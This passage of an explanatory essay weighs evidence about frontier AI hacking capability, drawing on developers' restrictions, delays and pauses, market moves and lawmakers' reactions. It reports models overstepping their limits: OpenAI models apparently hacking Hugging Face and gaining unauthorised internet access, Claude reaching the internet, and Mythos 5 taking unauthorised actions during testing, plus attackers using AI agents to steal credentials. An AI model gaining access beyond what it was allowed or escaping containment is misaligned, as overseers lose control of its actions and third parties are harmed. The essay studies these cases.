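SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents handled troubleshooting without an operator. This is evidence of speed and automation, but because the attacker broke in before using the agents, the case provides little evidence about whether the agents could have broken in themselves.

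### What companies do with their models

A developer's behaviour can reveal what its staff believe about a model, and they have seen more tests than anyone outside. An expensive action is better evidence of those beliefs than a statement is, but staff can still be wrong about what the model can do.

*Restricted release.* Anthropic said it could release Mythos only to a small group because the model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking, according to Fortune (2026). It also had other possible reasons to restrict the model, which was expensive to run. Anthropic may have been short of computing power, and exclusivity is good marketing. In June it released a safer version, which an executive told Axios was "deliberately more conservative". Extra safeguards wouldn't have made a wider release possible if cost or a shortage of chips had been the whole reason for the restriction. Marketing is harder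 to rule out, because safeguards also help to present the product as dangerous.

A company that restricts a model whenever it sees a one-in-ten chance of serious danger will restrict many models that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is therefore fair evidence that the company was worried, but much weaker evidence that the model had reached any particular capability level.

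*Delayed launch.* OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August after deciding that it could not rule out Critical capability. But according to Axios, an OpenAI engineer said at the Black Hat conference that the company was already slowing some of its research that week to improve security. OpenAI also had good reason to look careful. On the day it announced its concern about Astra, Fortune ran a story headlined *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI millions*. It is unclear how much the delay set OpenAI back, because the company hadn't given a launch date and released Astra four weeks later.

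Suppose a developer would delay a model 70% of the time if it met the threshold. If the developer had no other reason to wait, it might delay a model below the threshold only 10% of the time. A delay would then be seven times as likely if the model met the threshold, and would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it did from 20% to 64%. After a damaging security failure, the developer might delay a model below the threshold 35% of the time. A delay would then be only twice as likely if the model met the threshold, and would raise the same estimate from 20% to 33%. The second case seems closer to OpenAI's situation in August.

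*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also stopped all work on the prototype and locked away its weights. The most obvious cause of these major steps was a containment failure, which a company would have to fix however capable the model was. Anthropic's conduct supports this reading. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and the cases turned out to involve only basic techniques.

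The absence of a pause is even weaker evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic once promised to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer who paused alone could make the world less safe. It might now keep training a model that it would previously have paused.

A developer's conduct also overlaps with other evidence. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its internal tests. In August, before OpenAI had published any scores, the slowdown was one of the few signs of what those tests had found. Once the results came out in September, the slowdown added little, and giving both full weight counts the same tests twice.

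### Markets, lawmakers and officials

Security companies' shares fell after the Mythos leak, when most traders had only the leaked draft and the reporting on it, with no test results of their own. The fall shows that traders expected trouble for those companies, but they may not have been judging the model's ability to attack. They may have feared that customers would use AI instead of buying security products.

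Lawmakers often react before the evidence is available. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That was two days after OpenAI admitted its part and more than a month before the technical report. A Senate letter about the Meta case, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), cites a Reuters story in its first footnote. The letter refers to "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access", which describes OpenAI's case much better than Meta's, where a configuration error had left the connection open. Such letters may justify new rules, but they are no stronger as evidence about a model than the news stories they rely on.

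Official activity can be a sign that officials lack information. In May, Fortune described a "panic" over Mythos and reported that the US Commerce Department had signed agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The department later removed the announcement from its website. An agreement to test a model shows only that the government wants to know what the model can do, though the test results may be very informative.

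Reactions add evidence when the people reacting have seen something that others haven't, so a mild warning from an institute that has run the model deserves more weight than an alarmed one from an office that has only read about it. AISI had first-hand evidence when it reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this happened during AISI's own testing, in which the model's internet access was intentional.
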